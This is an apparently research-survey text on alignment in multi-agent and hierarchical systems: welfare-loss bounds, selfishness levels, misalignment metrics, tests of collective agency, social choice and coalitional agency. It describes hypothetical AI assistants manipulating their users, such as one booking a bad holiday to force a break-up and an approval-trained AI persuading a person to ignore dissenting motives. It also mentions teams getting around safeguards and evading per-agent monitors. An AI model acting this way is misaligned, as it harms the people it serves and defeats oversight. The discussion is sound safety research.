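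When firm B restrains, firm A's best reply is to overdraw, and its worst is to restrain. Anyone who judged an agent's individual capability from a season of successful cooperation would therefore conclude that it was incompetent. Sourbut and colleagues note that one has to observe agents both alone and together to tell the two kinds of capability apart.

Their main theorem limits how much the principals can lose. The loss is the gap between the best average welfare the principals could have had and what they actually get:

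loss ≤ *D* + *r* × [(*E* − *F*) + (1 − *C*)(*M* − *E*)] + *R*

*D* depends on how far the agents' preferences differ from their principals', and is zero when individual alignment is perfect. *M*, *E* and *F* are levels of the agents' own average welfare. *M* is the highest they could achieve, *E* is what they get in the worst equilibrium, and *F* is the lowest it can fall if each agent makes mistakes as large as its individual capability allows. *C* is collective capability. The factor *r* converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units, and *R* is a remainder.

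For two faithful and competent agents at the shared supply, *D* and *R* are 0, *r* is 1, *E* and *F* are both 1, *M* is 2 and *C* is 0. By the formula, the firms lose at most 1 each on average. They lose exactly 1, since each earns 1 and could have earned 2.

The remainder *R* covers losses that can occur even when every agent is faithful to its principal, competent and fully cooperative. Suppose firm A's agent counts each unit of profit as 1 and firm B's agent counts it as 10. Each agent still ranks outcomes exactly as its firm does, so individual alignment is perfect. If the agents cooperate to maximise their combined score, mutual restraint gives them 2 + 20 = 22 and letting only B overdraw gives them 0 + 30 = 30, so they let B overdraw. Firm A gets nothing, and total profit is 3 instead of 4. The remainder disappears if the agents give the principals the right relative weights, or if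 all the agents want the same thing.

A second bound, on collective alignment, limits the gap between the best attainable welfare and the ideal in which everyone gets their favourite outcome at once. In the shared-supply case, the ideal average is 3, because each firm would most like to be the only one to overdraw, and the best attainable average is 2.

Good scores on some of the measures cannot make up for bad scores on others. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly aligned and competent agents can still lose nearly all the welfare at stake. For example, each firm's profit could instead be 100 for mutual restraint, 101 for overdrawing alone, 0 for restraining alone, and 1 for mutual overdrawing. Overdrawing would still earn a firm one unit more whatever the other firm does, so both firms would end up with 1 instead of 100.

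Players with nearly identical preferences may still reach a poor outcome. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower amount, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, and both would be happy with 100. But 99 is a better reply to 100, 98 is a better reply to 99, and so on down to 2, which is the only equilibrium. This is why Sourbut and colleagues need to measure collective capability separately from alignment.

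They also prove that the four measures can take any combination of values if one can choose both the principals and the agents. For given principals, the measures constrain each other. If the two firms replace agents that want the highest total profit with faithful ones, individual alignment rises from 0.42 to 1 while collective alignment falls from 1 to 0.05. Agents can score 1 on both measures only if their principals agree.

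Sourbut and colleagues ran experiments on games with randomly generated payoffs. They varied one measure at a time, held the others at 0.9, and generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each at every step. The principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment affected welfare more than capability did, perhaps because coordination is easy in such small games. Low collective alignment capped welfare even when the other measures were nearly ideal. The same pattern appeared in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, though the bounds became looser.

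They then tried to estimate the measures from samples of play. Alignment was much easier to infer than capability, because judging capability requires comparing what agents achieved with outcomes that may never have occurred. Both experiments support the mathematics, but they used random payoffs, which give little evidence of how common each failure is among real AI systems. The model also leaves out principals who act for themselves or share an agent.

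### How much agents would have to care about each other

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure how far the goals of faithful agents would have to change to get them out of a social dilemma. They add *a* times the total welfare to each player's own payoff. The *selfishness level* of a game is the smallest *a* at which an outcome with the highest total welfare becomes a Nash equilibrium.

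In the shared-supply case, total profit is highest, at 4, when both firms restrain. With the extra term, each firm then gets 2 + 4*a*. If one firm overdraws, its own profit rises to 3 but the total falls to 3, so it gets 3 + 3*a*. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if 2 + 4*a* is at least 3 + 3*a*, which holds when *a* is at least 1, so the selfishness level is 1.

When *a* is exactly 1, this guarantee is weak because both firms are indifferent between their options, so mutual overdrawing is still an equilibrium. If *a* is slightly higher, each firm does better by restraining itself, whatever the other does.

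Apt and Schäfer show that the level depends on the *appeal factor* of leaving the best outcome, which is the gain to the player who leaves divided by the loss in total welfare. In the shared supply, the player gains 1 and total welfare falls by 1, so the factor is 1. In the traveller's dilemma it is at most 0.5, because a player who names 99 instead of 100 gains 1 and lowers the total by 2. The traveller's dilemma therefore needs less concern for others to fix than the shared supply does, even though a measure of how bad the equilibrium is would rank it as the worse of the two.

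Increasing the group size can raise or lower the selfishness level, depending on the game. If restraint costs a firm 1 and gives 2 to each of the other firms, the level falls from 1 with two firms to about 0.06 with ten, because each act of restraint benefits more firms. In a public goods game, players pay into a pot, which grows by half before they share it equally. The level in this game rises from 0.5 with two players to 1.7 with ten, because each player gets back a smaller part of what it pays in.

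Some games have an infinite level, including a version of the tragedy of the commons in which players may take any fraction of a resource. Starting from the best total, a player who takes slightly more gains in proportion to the extra amount, while the total falls only in proportion to its square, so the appeal factor grows without limit as the extra amount shrinks. Apt and Schäfer take this to mean that no amount of shared welfare will make the players choose the best outcome. That is correct, but the players can still come close. With two players and no concern for the total, the symmetric equilibrium gives 89% of the best total, and with *a* = 1 it gives 98%. For water, where firms can pump any amount, it would be more useful to know how much weight on the total is needed to get close to the best outcome.

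Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, raise two other objections to the selfishness level. It does not explain where the extra reward would come from, and it only requires that a best outcome be *an* equilibrium, so players may still reach a worse one. They propose instead a contract, signed before play, in which each player passes on a fixed share of its rewards. They look for the largest share that players can keep while cooperation is still the best choice whatever the others do.

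Suppose each of the two firms keeps a share *s* of its profit and gives the rest to the other. If firm B restrains, firm A ends up with 2 by restraining and 3*s* by overdrawing. If B overdraws, A gets 3(1 − *s*) by restraining and 1 by overdrawing. In both cases restraint is at least as good when *s* is no more than two thirds, so each firm has to pass on at least a third of its profit. This matches the selfishness level of 1, at which a firm also gives its own profit twice the weight of its neighbour's.

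The two approaches differ in larger groups because contracts can direct money to the members whose actions matter. In a ring of ten firms, for example, each firm's restraint might be worth 2 to the next firm and nothing to the others. If every firm had to divide its transfers equally among the other nine, it could keep only 2/11 (18%) of its profit. If it paid only the neighbour whose pumping affects it, it could keep two thirds, however many firms there were.

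This is the most practical of the measures, since its result is also a proposed contract. It requires a common currency and a way to enforce the contract, and Willis and colleagues leave the fairness of the resulting division for later work. Finding the best contract can also be slow, because their program has to consider every combination of choices, which for 20 firms means more than ten million conditions. Finally, the contract relies on agents that faithfully pursue profit, since moving a third of the profit to the neighbour doesn't affect an agent that only wants to pump.

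### Misalignment across a population

Payoff tables are hard to obtain for thousands of people and AI systems. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) measures misalignment using only a list of agents and their goals. It adapts a model of public controversy and defines misalignment in one "problem area" as the probability that two agents picked at random have conflicting goals. Conflict can be partial, so each pair of goals gets a number from 0 to 1. To combine several areas, the paper weights each pair by how much the two agents care about the area and then takes the average.

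One example involves a shop, its customer and the AI system that recommends products. When the customer orders groceries, all three have fairly compatible goals, and misalignment is 0.09. When the system promotes household goods late at night to a customer who wants to avoid impulse buying, misalignment is 0.42. The average is 0.26. The same agents can therefore be well aligned in one area and badly aligned in another, which a single verdict of "aligned" or "misaligned" would hide. However, the researchers estimated the conflict values and weights behind these figures themselves.

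Averaging can also hide a much higher misalignment score on a single issue. In another example, Kierans and colleagues considered eight kinds of traffic event involving self-driving cars and pedestrians. They found low misalignment in almost every case, even when they assumed complete conflict, because the agents give most of the events little weight. With equal numbers of cars and pedestrians, hitting a pedestrian would score about 0.35 on its own, but averaging it with seven less important events, such as keeping an appropriate speed, lowers the score to about 0.11.

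Counting individuals is a bigger problem for AI agents, because people can copy them. Suppose 50 agents aim to pump more water and 50 aim to pump less. The chance that a random pair disagrees is 0.51. If the first group's owner makes copies until it has 450 agents, the chance falls to 0.18. Measured misalignment has dropped by almost two thirds, even though no agent's goal has changed and the agents trying to save water are now in a weaker position.

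### Changing goals and agents made of agents

Every measure here describes a fixed set of agents with fixed goals. Kierans and colleagues list this among their assumptions, along with the absence of hierarchy, power and mutually supporting goals. They suggest repeating the measurement over time, which would record changes in goals but not show whether those changes were improvements.

Suppose both firms start with agents that pursue the highest total profit, then keep training each agent on its own firm's results. Overdrawing always brings a firm one unit more, so the training pushes each agent towards pursuing only its own firm's profit. Measured individual alignment would rise from 0.42 to 1, while each firm's profit would fall from 2 to 1.

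Behaviour can also depend on history when the payoffs stay the same. Barfuss and colleagues modelled two learning agents that share an environment which may collapse if they act selfishly. The agents' behaviour depends on the weight they give to future rewards, from 0 to 1. Below 0.7 they always learn to be selfish, and above 0.85 they always learn to cooperate. When Barfuss and colleagues raised this weight slowly during learning, the agents switched to cooperation at about 0.83. When they lowered it again, the agents kept cooperating until about 0.7. At 0.75, the same agents in the same environment may therefore be selfish or cooperative depending on their history, but a selfishness level calculated from the rewards would be the same in both cases.

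Measuring alignment is difficult in a different way when an agent is itself made of agents. Sourbut and colleagues describe a vertical relation between a principal and its agent, but their model gives a firm a profit in each outcome and doesn't treat it as made up of the agents that work for it. If the owners want money and half the staff live in the village with the wells, somebody has to decide whose wishes that profit figure represents before anyone can measure how faithful the pumping agent is.

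The choice of level can change measured misalignment even when everyone inside a firm agrees. If two firms have completely conflicting goals, their misalignment on Kierans and colleagues' measure is 1, because a random pair of firms always disagrees. If the agents are instead the people in those firms, with ten in each who all share its goal, misalignment is 0.53, because two people picked at random often come from the same firm. The dispute is the same in both cases, and the right figure depends on whether a firm counts as one agent or as ten.

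## When a group of agents counts as an agent

A firm's measured misalignment can depend on whether it counts as one agent or as ten, so researchers need a way to decide. They have three main kinds of test. One is whether people can predict the group well by treating it as an agent. Another is whether the whole group contains information about its future that no member contains alone. In the third, researchers fit a model of a single mind to the group's behaviour. This test comes from active inference, a theory that models an agent as acting to make its own predictions come true.

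### Predicting the group as one agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict a system. The physical stance uses the laws of physics, the design stance uses what the system is built to do, and the intentional stance assumes that the system has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. Kulveit treats a group as a superagent if it is useful to take the intentional stance towards it, and is most interested in cases where the stance works for both the group and its members, as with a company and its staff. Kulveit uses this as a working rule and admits to having no satisfactory answer yet to the question of when a group counts as an agent.

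The intentional stance can work better for a group than for its individual members. In the conversation with Filan, Kulveit said that it sometimes makes sense to model followers of a certain religion as slightly robotic people who carry out a strategy that benefits the group.

"Useful" has to mean more useful than the alternatives. One reader of Kulveit's dialogue objected on these grounds that people can model the human mind as many agents, but the model is of little use.

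Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) formalize the predictive test in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. Any system is trivially an agent if all outcomes satisfy its supposed goal equally well, so they also require that the system would change its policy in some changed circumstances. For groups, they compare two calculations. Suppose a tax changes what the members want. The first calculation is to work out what every member will do and then describe the result for the group. The second is to translate the tax into a change in the group's supposed goal and work out what a single agent with that goal would do. The single-agent description is valid if the two calculations agree for every change under study.

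A group can count as an agent with a goal that none of its members has. In a common type of learning program, a critic tries to predict the reward for each action, and an actor picks the action that the critic rates highest. Neither aims at the reward itself. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version, the pair counts as a single agent that maximises reward. This matters for safety because a standard analysis of the separate parts misses the combined agent's incentive to manipulate its surroundings.

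The researchers also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and its citizens care about their own country's pollution and the world total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by modelling each country as one agent. The baseline was to predict no change.

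| Voting rule | Reduction in prediction error |
|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty worthwhile, and the country picks the level with the highest total welfare | 95.0% |
| The country picks the median vote | 88.6% |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | −9.3% |

The first result is unsurprising, because under that rule the country's goal has exactly the mathematical form built into the model. The median result is more informative because it wasn't guaranteed. The random rule is harder to interpret, because the country behaves like the citizen who wins each draw, and so like a different agent each time. A poor prediction can therefore mean that a group has no goal or that its goal keeps changing.

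Whether two agents count as a single agent depends on how they reason as well as on what they want. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with a game that has the same structure as the choice between two metering methods. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick the better method. Two agents that share a goal but each respond to what the other is doing can stay with the worse one, so describing them as a single agent gives a wrong prediction. That description becomes correct if each agent chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt.

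### Information that no member carries

*Synergy* is information that several parts provide only when taken together. For example, if two pumps are each on or off at random, knowing the state of one doesn't help predict whether exactly one is running, but knowing both states is enough to tell.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in groups playing a guessing game. Ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot see each other's guesses and do not know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react in the same way, they overshoot together and then undershoot together, so they need to settle into different roles. Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts:

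- *Plain*: only the rules of the game.
- *Persona*: the rules, plus an invented person for each agent to play, with a job, personality and values.
- *Thinking about others*: a persona, plus an instruction to consider what the other agents might do.

One of Riedl's measures compares the whole with its parts:

score = *I*(*V* now; *V* next) − sum over agents of *I*(*X* now; *V* next)

*V* is the group's error in a round, and *X* is one agent's guess, adjusted for the target. *I* is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive score means that the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the total from each agent's guess taken separately. Another measure tests for synergy between pairs of agents and does not require choosing *V*.

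The raw score can be misleadingly high or low. In one example, two unrelated shoppers each have a one-half chance of being inside a shop, and neither moves. The number inside now gives 1.5 bits of information about the number inside a minute later, while each shopper's position gives 0.5, so the score is 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. In another, ten agents in lockstep are all high or all low, with equal chances, and stay that way. The group's state gives one bit about its next state, but so does each agent's, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9.

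Riedl guards against the shoppers' problem by comparing each group with shuffled versions of its own data, some of which keep each agent's habits but break the coordination between agents. After such corrections, both measures were above zero with all three prompts. However, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the whole-against-parts test at the usual 5% level, no more than expected by chance. The evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups, so it is of little use for judging any particular team.

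Groups could also show synergy without working together. Plain groups showed clear synergy, but the combined guesses of any three agents gave no measurable information about the group's next error. When agents were told to think about the others, their combined guesses did give such information, and agents in more of the groups took on distinct roles. Some drew on their personas, and one justified a guess by citing its experience of "corraling cattle or wrangling numbers". Even then, the guesses of three agents usually gave no more information than those of the best pair among them.

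The groups succeeded about equally often with all three prompts. Neither synergy nor overlap between agents' information on its own predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl takes this to mean that a good team needs a common direction and different contributions, as human teams do.

Three of the four other models Riedl tried gave similar results, while a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed to stop overshooting. All these results come from one game and models that are now old. Riedl also warns that synergy does not imply sophisticated thought, since it occurs in systems as simple as the spread of a contagion.

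In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose that emergent behaviour always requires the system to carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. This would make it possible to test loose claims that a system is "more than the sum of its parts". But there are several ways to calculate synergy, based on requirements that cannot all hold at once, and Riedl and Rosas conclude that none is best in every case. Two careful researchers could therefore disagree about whether the same team's behaviour is emergent. The full calculation is also infeasible for systems with six or more parts.

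### Fitting a model of one mind to a group

In active inference, an agent constantly predicts what it will sense. When a prediction is wrong, the agent can revise its beliefs or act to make the prediction true. Kulveit gave Filan the example of a person who predicts holding a cup of tea and then picks one up. Some predictions, such as that of a normal body temperature, hardly change, and these work like goals. Kulveit said that neuroscientists broadly accept the part about perception but disagree about action, and compared the theory's unfinished mathematics to physics in the 1920s.

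The theory requires a boundary, called a *Markov blanket*, between the agent and its surroundings. It consists of the states through which the two affect each other, such as those of a person's senses and muscles. Given the state of the blanket, the inside provides no further information about the outside. Under the theory, a group that has such a boundary can itself be described as an agent.

Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025), in *As One and Many*, built a group with a boundary and tried to infer its "mind" from its behaviour. The group repeatedly chose among three slot machines, one of which paid out 80% of the time and the other two 20%. One agent passed the results to between 4 and 100 internal agents, which voted on the next machine, and another agent turned their votes into a choice. Waade and colleagues then fitted the model they had used for the members to the group as a whole,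 and estimated the group's *action precision*, which is how reliably it picks the option it considers best.

When the members were identical and the group chose each option with probability proportional to its votes, the group had the same precision as each member. When the members' precision varied, the group's precision was close to their average. The group became much more decisive than its members when the option with the most votes always won. For instance, suppose each of 100 members picks the best of three machines half the time and each of the other two machines a quarter of the time. The group then picks the best machine half the time under proportional voting, but more than 99% of the time if the machine with the most votes always wins. Conflicting preferences made the group look less decisive and more erratic.

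This method gives more detail than a yes-or-no answer, but it assumes much of what one would like to test. Waade and colleagues set the boundary by hand and chose the type of model in advance. They also point out that different minds can behave identically. For example, a group with no preference behaves the same as one that has a preference but acts on it very unreliably.

A fish school is a harder case because the fish do not vote or even estimate where the water gets darker. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (Heins, 2026) simulates fish that only swim more slowly in darker water and follow their neighbours, yet the school finds shade. The paper shows that the differences in speed contain an estimate of the direction of darker water, and it models the school as acting on that estimate. The estimate scored 0.97 for schools of 64 but 0.54 for schools of 256, where 1 is the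 exact direction and 0 is no agreement. The model also became overconfident in larger schools. With 128 fish, its squared errors were about three times what it predicted. This account's failures can be measured, which is an advantage over merely saying that the school "senses" shade.

Such matches between levels may be rare. *Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (Heins and others, 2022) proved a match for specially designed agents but called it "very fragile", because simple changes to the agents or their interactions broke it.

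### Five hard cases

No one seems to have run all three tests on the same groups, so the entries below are judgements based on how each test works.

| Group | Predictable as one agent? | Synergy? | Fits a model of one mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd in a mall | No, individual errands predict more | Little, unless people react to jams | No, it lacks a stable boundary |
| Ant colony | Yes, as a seeker of food and safety | Probably | Probably, with foragers as the boundary |
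| University tea society | Somewhat | Only if several people run it | Perhaps, but it does too little to tell |
| Market | For some purposes | Probably, since prices combine what traders know | Hardly, as most traders deal with outsiders |
| Team of copies of one model | Often | None in lockstep, some if the copies vary | Yes, and it may resemble a single copy |

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group is not a non-trivial agent if no member would ever change its policy, provided that the group-level description keeps all the information the members act on. This seems to exclude an ant colony whose ants follow simple, hard-wired rules, although the colony looks like the easiest case because it adapts when somebody moves the food or blocks a path. One could answer that evolution would have produced different rules in different surroundings, but then the colony is an agent only over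 many generations.

If one enthusiast runs the tea society, that person's plans contain all the information about its next meeting. There is then no synergy, and the society is little more than that person's hobby. With the market, the problem is that the intentional stance adds nothing. Under textbook conditions, prices settle where the total gains from trade are largest, as if the market had that goal, but we can predict the same prices from supply and demand without mentioning goals.

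The tests conflict most over copies of one model. Riedl and Rosas write that perfectly synchronised or cloned parts can provide only redundant information. But Riedl's plain groups, made up of ten copies of one model with the same instructions, did show synergy, probably because language models generate text partly at random and the copies diverged. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it an open question how far groups built from one model can gain from synergy.

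A reviewer of Kulveit's dialogue suggested a toy test for this case. A choice shows intent if some set of beliefs and goals would make it the single best option. Suppose two players can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin, and both toss. Each may have a good reason to toss, such as an opponent who would anticipate any definite choice. But the pair has no opponent to outwit, so tossing both coins only gives it the average of four definite outcomes. That average can't be better than the best of the four, so tossing is never the pair's single best option. By this test, the players show intent individually but not as a pair.

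The two identical agents at the pumps are in the same position. Each does best by tossing a coin, whereas a single agent controlling both pumps would switch one on.

The reviewer agreed that it is worth finding out when a system of agents counts as one agent, but was not fully convinced that the hierarchical frame is important. An answer might even make the frame less necessary, because if a person made of many parts can be treated as one agent, alignment researchers can worry less about the parts. The reviewer would generally develop the theory of single agents first, though starting from groups might also be useful. Starting with single agents makes sense because the predictive and active inference tests both use an idea of an agent that comes from theories of individuals, so any problems with that idea also affect the tests.

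### Dependence on the observer's frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that even a single system is an agent only relative to a frame, which consists of four choices:

- where the system ends and its surroundings begin
- which variables could count as the source of its actions
- what counts as a meaningful goal
- which changes in behaviour count as adapting

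A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, unless some principle excludes such goals. Abel and colleagues call the choice of principle arbitrary and leave open how to make it, but they mention predictive power as a possible guide.

"Arbitrary" seems too strong. Once somebody has decided what to predict and which changes to consider, some frames do better than others, as the voting simulation shows. But people with different purposes will still choose different frames.

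Researchers from different fields could disagree about whether a firm run entirely by AI agents is aligned. An economist might find it well aligned because it obeys the law, uses resources efficiently and makes money for its shareholders. A decision theorist might agree because every agent in it pursues its assigned objective. But a researcher on cooperation might see that the firm is driving its competitors into a dangerous race, and a biologist might see a system so streamlined that one shock could destroy it.

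These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. The firm can serve its shareholders and harm the public, so the verdicts are compatible once we specify whose interests each one concerns. Fragility is a different defect from having the wrong goals. We still have to choose where to draw the agent's boundary. If the firm's AI suppliers adjust to its plans so closely that they behave as part of it, an audit limited to the legal firm could miss the larger agent that they form together.

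### Alignment without a decisive test

People can measure many harms without deciding whether a group is an agent. A regulator can see that the water level is falling whether or not the firms, their teams or the market count as agents. Jørgensen and colleagues worry about groups that combine individually harmless abilities to get around safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. Developers can test directly whether a team can do this.

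The tests are still useful for narrower decisions. If a single-agent model predicts how a group responds to new incentives, a regulator can use it to choose a fine without simulating every member. If a team shows synergy, monitors that watch each agent separately may miss something visible only when the agents are considered together. But a team without synergy may also be one an overseer should worry about, such as ten copies that overdraw in lockstep, which have a strongly negative score on Riedl's measure.

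In Waade and colleagues' voting results, switching the same members from proportional to majority voting made the group far more decisive. This is a reason to test a team together with its decision rule. A developer who had approved a cautious team under proportional voting would need to test it again under majority voting.

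## How the goals of parts combine into the goals of a whole

Even if a firm or a team behaves like one agent, it is unclear how its goals depend on those of its members. Some may be the members' goals added together. Others may be compromises that no member would have picked alone, or aims the group has for its members, such as making them more loyal. Economists and political scientists have several theories of how preferences combine, but none was designed for agents that contain other agents at every level.

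### Kulveit's three requirements

Kulveit asks three things of a theory of agents within agents:

- The objects at every level must be of the same type. If agents go in and a contract comes out, the theory fails, because nobody can then treat the result as a member of something larger.
- The theory must be expressive enough for real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where a superagent gains agency at its subagents' expense.
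- The objects must represent intentions, in the form of something like beliefs and goals.

The second requirement is harder to meet than it may seem. A firm can hold beliefs that its staff do not, and it can have goals about its staff, so influence has to run both up and down. In its call for a "vertical game theory", the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group complained that existing mathematics often covers only the influence of individuals on the group. Models of a market and its traders cover both directions, but the researchers found that these models allow too narrow a range of interactions.

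The third requirement counts against Cartesian frames, in which the mathematician Scott Garrabrant describes an agent by the choices open to it and the worlds that could result. Kulveit finds them better suited to actions than to beliefs or goals. Active inference comes closer, because it treats beliefs and goals as the same kind of thing and lets predictions flow in both directions.

Kulveit most hopes for a theory that could define kindness between a whole and its parts. Some people run what Kulveit calls an internal dictatorship, in which they suppress many of their own motives, while others try to reach arrangements that all their desires can trust. One reader doubted that a single formalism was the right aim, since economists and psychologists use many partial tools to understand complex systems. Kulveit replied that mathematics would help people specify how an AI's values may change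 over time, and that this specification would hold up better as AI becomes more intelligent.

### Votes, weighted sums and open games

Social choice theory studies rules that turn individual preferences into a collective one. It often fails the first requirement. Suppose firm A has three owners who vote on what to plant:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1** | Tomatoes | Lettuce | Beans |
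| **Owner 2** | Lettuce | Beans | Tomatoes |
| **Owner 3** | Beans | Tomatoes | Lettuce |

Suppose a firm with three owners decides by majority vote. Two of the three prefer tomatoes to lettuce, two prefer lettuce to beans, and two prefer beans to tomatoes. Each owner has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no rule based on rankings can always avoid such cycles and meet a few mild conditions, unless one member dictates the result.

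In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) point to other gaps in social choice theory. The theory usually assumes that all members of a group share the same picture of the world, and they know of little work in it on members who have limited time to think or whose preferences change.

The economist John Harsanyi used more information than rankings. He assumed that each member and the group as a whole maximise expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In 1955 he proved that if the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. Such a group has goals in the same sense that its members do.

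Ngo objects that a weighted sum is too rigid. Suppose the two vegetable firms merge and have 10 units of water to divide between their fields, and each side values every unit equally. If the sum gives firm A's side more weight, that side gets all the water. With equal weights, the merged firm is indifferent between all possible divisions, so a tiny bribe could decide the split. It also can't prefer a fair coin toss to both of the toss's possible results, because the expected utility of the toss is the average of their utilities.

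A commenter replied that the example is unfair to Harsanyi. If each side values water at the square root of the amount, an even split has a total value of about 4.5 and giving everything to one side about 3.2, so the merged firm splits the water evenly. If the sides instead value every unit equally, they should be happy for the firm to send all the water wherever delivery is cheapest, since each can then expect slightly more than it would get from an even split. Ngo agreed, but said such deals fail when the bargaining is less than ideal. Each side has a reason to lie about its delivery costs, and a side that learns it will get no water has a reason to leave.

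Another candidate is compositional game theory, in which Jules Hedges, Neil Ghani and others use category theory to build large games out of small ones. An *open game* is a piece of a strategic situation that can be plugged into other pieces. Two open games plugged together make another open game, so the type stays the same at every level. For the two firms at the shared water supply, the result is a game in which mutual overdrawing is the stable outcome, but it doesn't give the pair a goal of its own. When Kulveit asked Claude for candidate theories, Claude had a similar worry about category theory in general, that its objects combine well but may leave out the intentions.

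### Coalitional agency

Ngo's own proposal, *coalitional agency*, treats an agent as a set of cooperating and competing subagents, each of which may have subagents of its own. Ngo approaches it from two directions.

The first starts with several expected utility maximisers that want to form a coalition. They can't foresee every decision they will face, so they bargain over a procedure for making decisions. The procedure should be *incentive-compatible*, meaning that each member does best by following it honestly. An example is letting one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece.

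The second starts with a single active inference agent. When its parts make different predictions, the standard theory averages them, weighted by confidence, so a part can gain influence by exaggerating its confidence. Ngo would have the parts bet on what will happen, bid for the right to carry out a plan, and vote on values. The vote would be a *random ballot*, in which each option's probability of winning equals its share of the votes. This gives two parts with different favourites a reason to switch their votes to a compromise, but also a reason to open with extreme demands.

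Ngo hypothesizes that both routes often lead to much the same design. The betting prices would then be the coalition's beliefs, and the result of the vote would be its goals. The first requirement depends on this, because Ngo concedes that a decision procedure by itself has no beliefs or goals and only turns the members' wishes into decisions. Such a procedure is much like the contract in Kulveit's example. Ngo called the work vague and tentative when presenting it in 2025.

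Some support comes from a theorem by Critch about a machine that serves parties with different beliefs. If its policy is Pareto-optimal by the parties' own beliefs, it must give more and more weight to whoever predicts events best. Suppose two parties start with equal weight, and each day one gives rain an 80% chance and the other 40%. After one rainy day the weights are 2 to 1, and after ten in a row they are 1,024 to 1. Ngo interprets this as the parties betting their influence, and as evidence that bargaining naturally leads to something like a prediction market. Kulveit and Hadshar find it "somewhat cruel" to apply the theorem to the parts of a person. A part could lose its say because it forecasts badly, and parts with simple values would have an advantage because they can devote more of their thinking to forecasts.

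One commenter defended the single utility maximiser by arguing that two AIs that merge should want a Pareto-optimal result, which only agents that maximise a weighted sum of utilities reach. Ngo answered that agents have to build their successor out of the agents that exist, and that making the whole fully consistent usually requires giving control to somebody the others don't trust. Democracies accept a good deal of inefficiency to avoid this.

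Trust may be easier to establish between machines, since two AI systems could watch each other build a successor from agreed code and then hand over their resources to it. Ngo accepts that this might work for systems whose code states their goals explicitly, but not for neural networks whose goals nobody can read. Even if its goals are readable, an agent could change itself before bargaining so that it really would be furious without a large share.

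Another critic pointed out that a basic chess program searches through moves and scores positions by a fixed rule, without any subagents. If every subagent had its own subagents, the division would never end. Ngo agrees that it ends, with subagents whose tasks, such as picking up a cup within the next second, are so narrow that it hardly matters whether we call the subagents planners or habits. Coalitions matter for agents that have to form new concepts. One part of such an agent may find no fault with a plan in the plan's own terms but still have good reason to expect it to fail, so that part needs a way to object.

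The critic also expected any successful coalition to turn its members into parts that serve a single purpose. The Portuguese man o' war, for example, is a colony of small organisms that looks like a single jellyfish. This is a good objection to the claim that advanced agents will stay coalitions, but a weaker one to studying coalitions, because a theory that starts with the unified agent can't describe how its members came to serve one purpose or what they lost.

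The proposal deals with strategy between members better than the older theories do, but it is less helpful on influence from above. It is also hard to test. One commenter asked what observations would show whether it is right, and Ngo's outline contains no clear answer.

### When a principal's parts disagree

The same problem arises in single-agent value alignment, because the principal may have conflicting parts. Kulveit and Hadshar ask whether a person would count as aligned with themselves under the definitions of alignment that developers apply to AI. They think the answer is no or unclear for most definitions.

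The toy model represents a person as several parts with a shared world model and a rule for combining what the parts want. In this model, "what the person wants" could mean the output of that rule, what each part wants separately, or the output of a Pareto-optimal rule.

Serving the combined goal can harm the parts that were outvoted. In one of Kulveit and Hadshar's examples, a person asks an AI assistant to help them be more productive at work. The assistant gets them to stop caring about friends, family, sport and art, which frees up attention for work, at least for a while.

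An assistant that serves the parts of a person can go against what the person decided. In another example, someone asks for a nice holiday destination for a couple. The assistant simulates years of the person's inner dialogue and concludes that only fear of living alone keeps the couple together, so it books somewhere horrible to bring on the break-up.

Developers could instead let an AI learn a model of the whole person, including the rule. Kulveit and Hadshar think the result might then depend less on the person's wishes than on which parts' values the AI can easily represent and compute.

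An AI trained to win approval might also change its principal. Suppose a person has five parts that vote on the AI's work, and three of them usually approve. The AI can try to please the other two, or it can persuade the person to ignore them. If persuasion is easier, training on approval will reward it, even if nobody intended that. This could create the pressure to become consistent that worried the Prague group.

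One of Ngo's commenters argued that if agents with explicit utility functions can merge easily, everyone else has a reason to become such an agent, either to join the winning coalition or to defend against it. People might do so before they understand what their utility function should be. Ngo thought simple, readable goals matter more for merging than utility functions do. Companies merge fairly easily because shareholder value is a simple goal. Royal marriages could unite countries because the interests of a royal family stood in for those of a whole population.

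Becoming more consistent is often good for people, and many work hard at it. The danger is that someone else chooses which parts of a person give way. Kulveit and Hadshar think that consulting people's preferences about their own preferences just moves the conflict up a level, since people have conflicting views about those too. Letting people deliberate for thousands of years in a protected setting would require an already well-aligned AI to run that setting. Leaving the problem to a future, more capable AI doesn't work either, because current systems already serve people with conflicting wishes.

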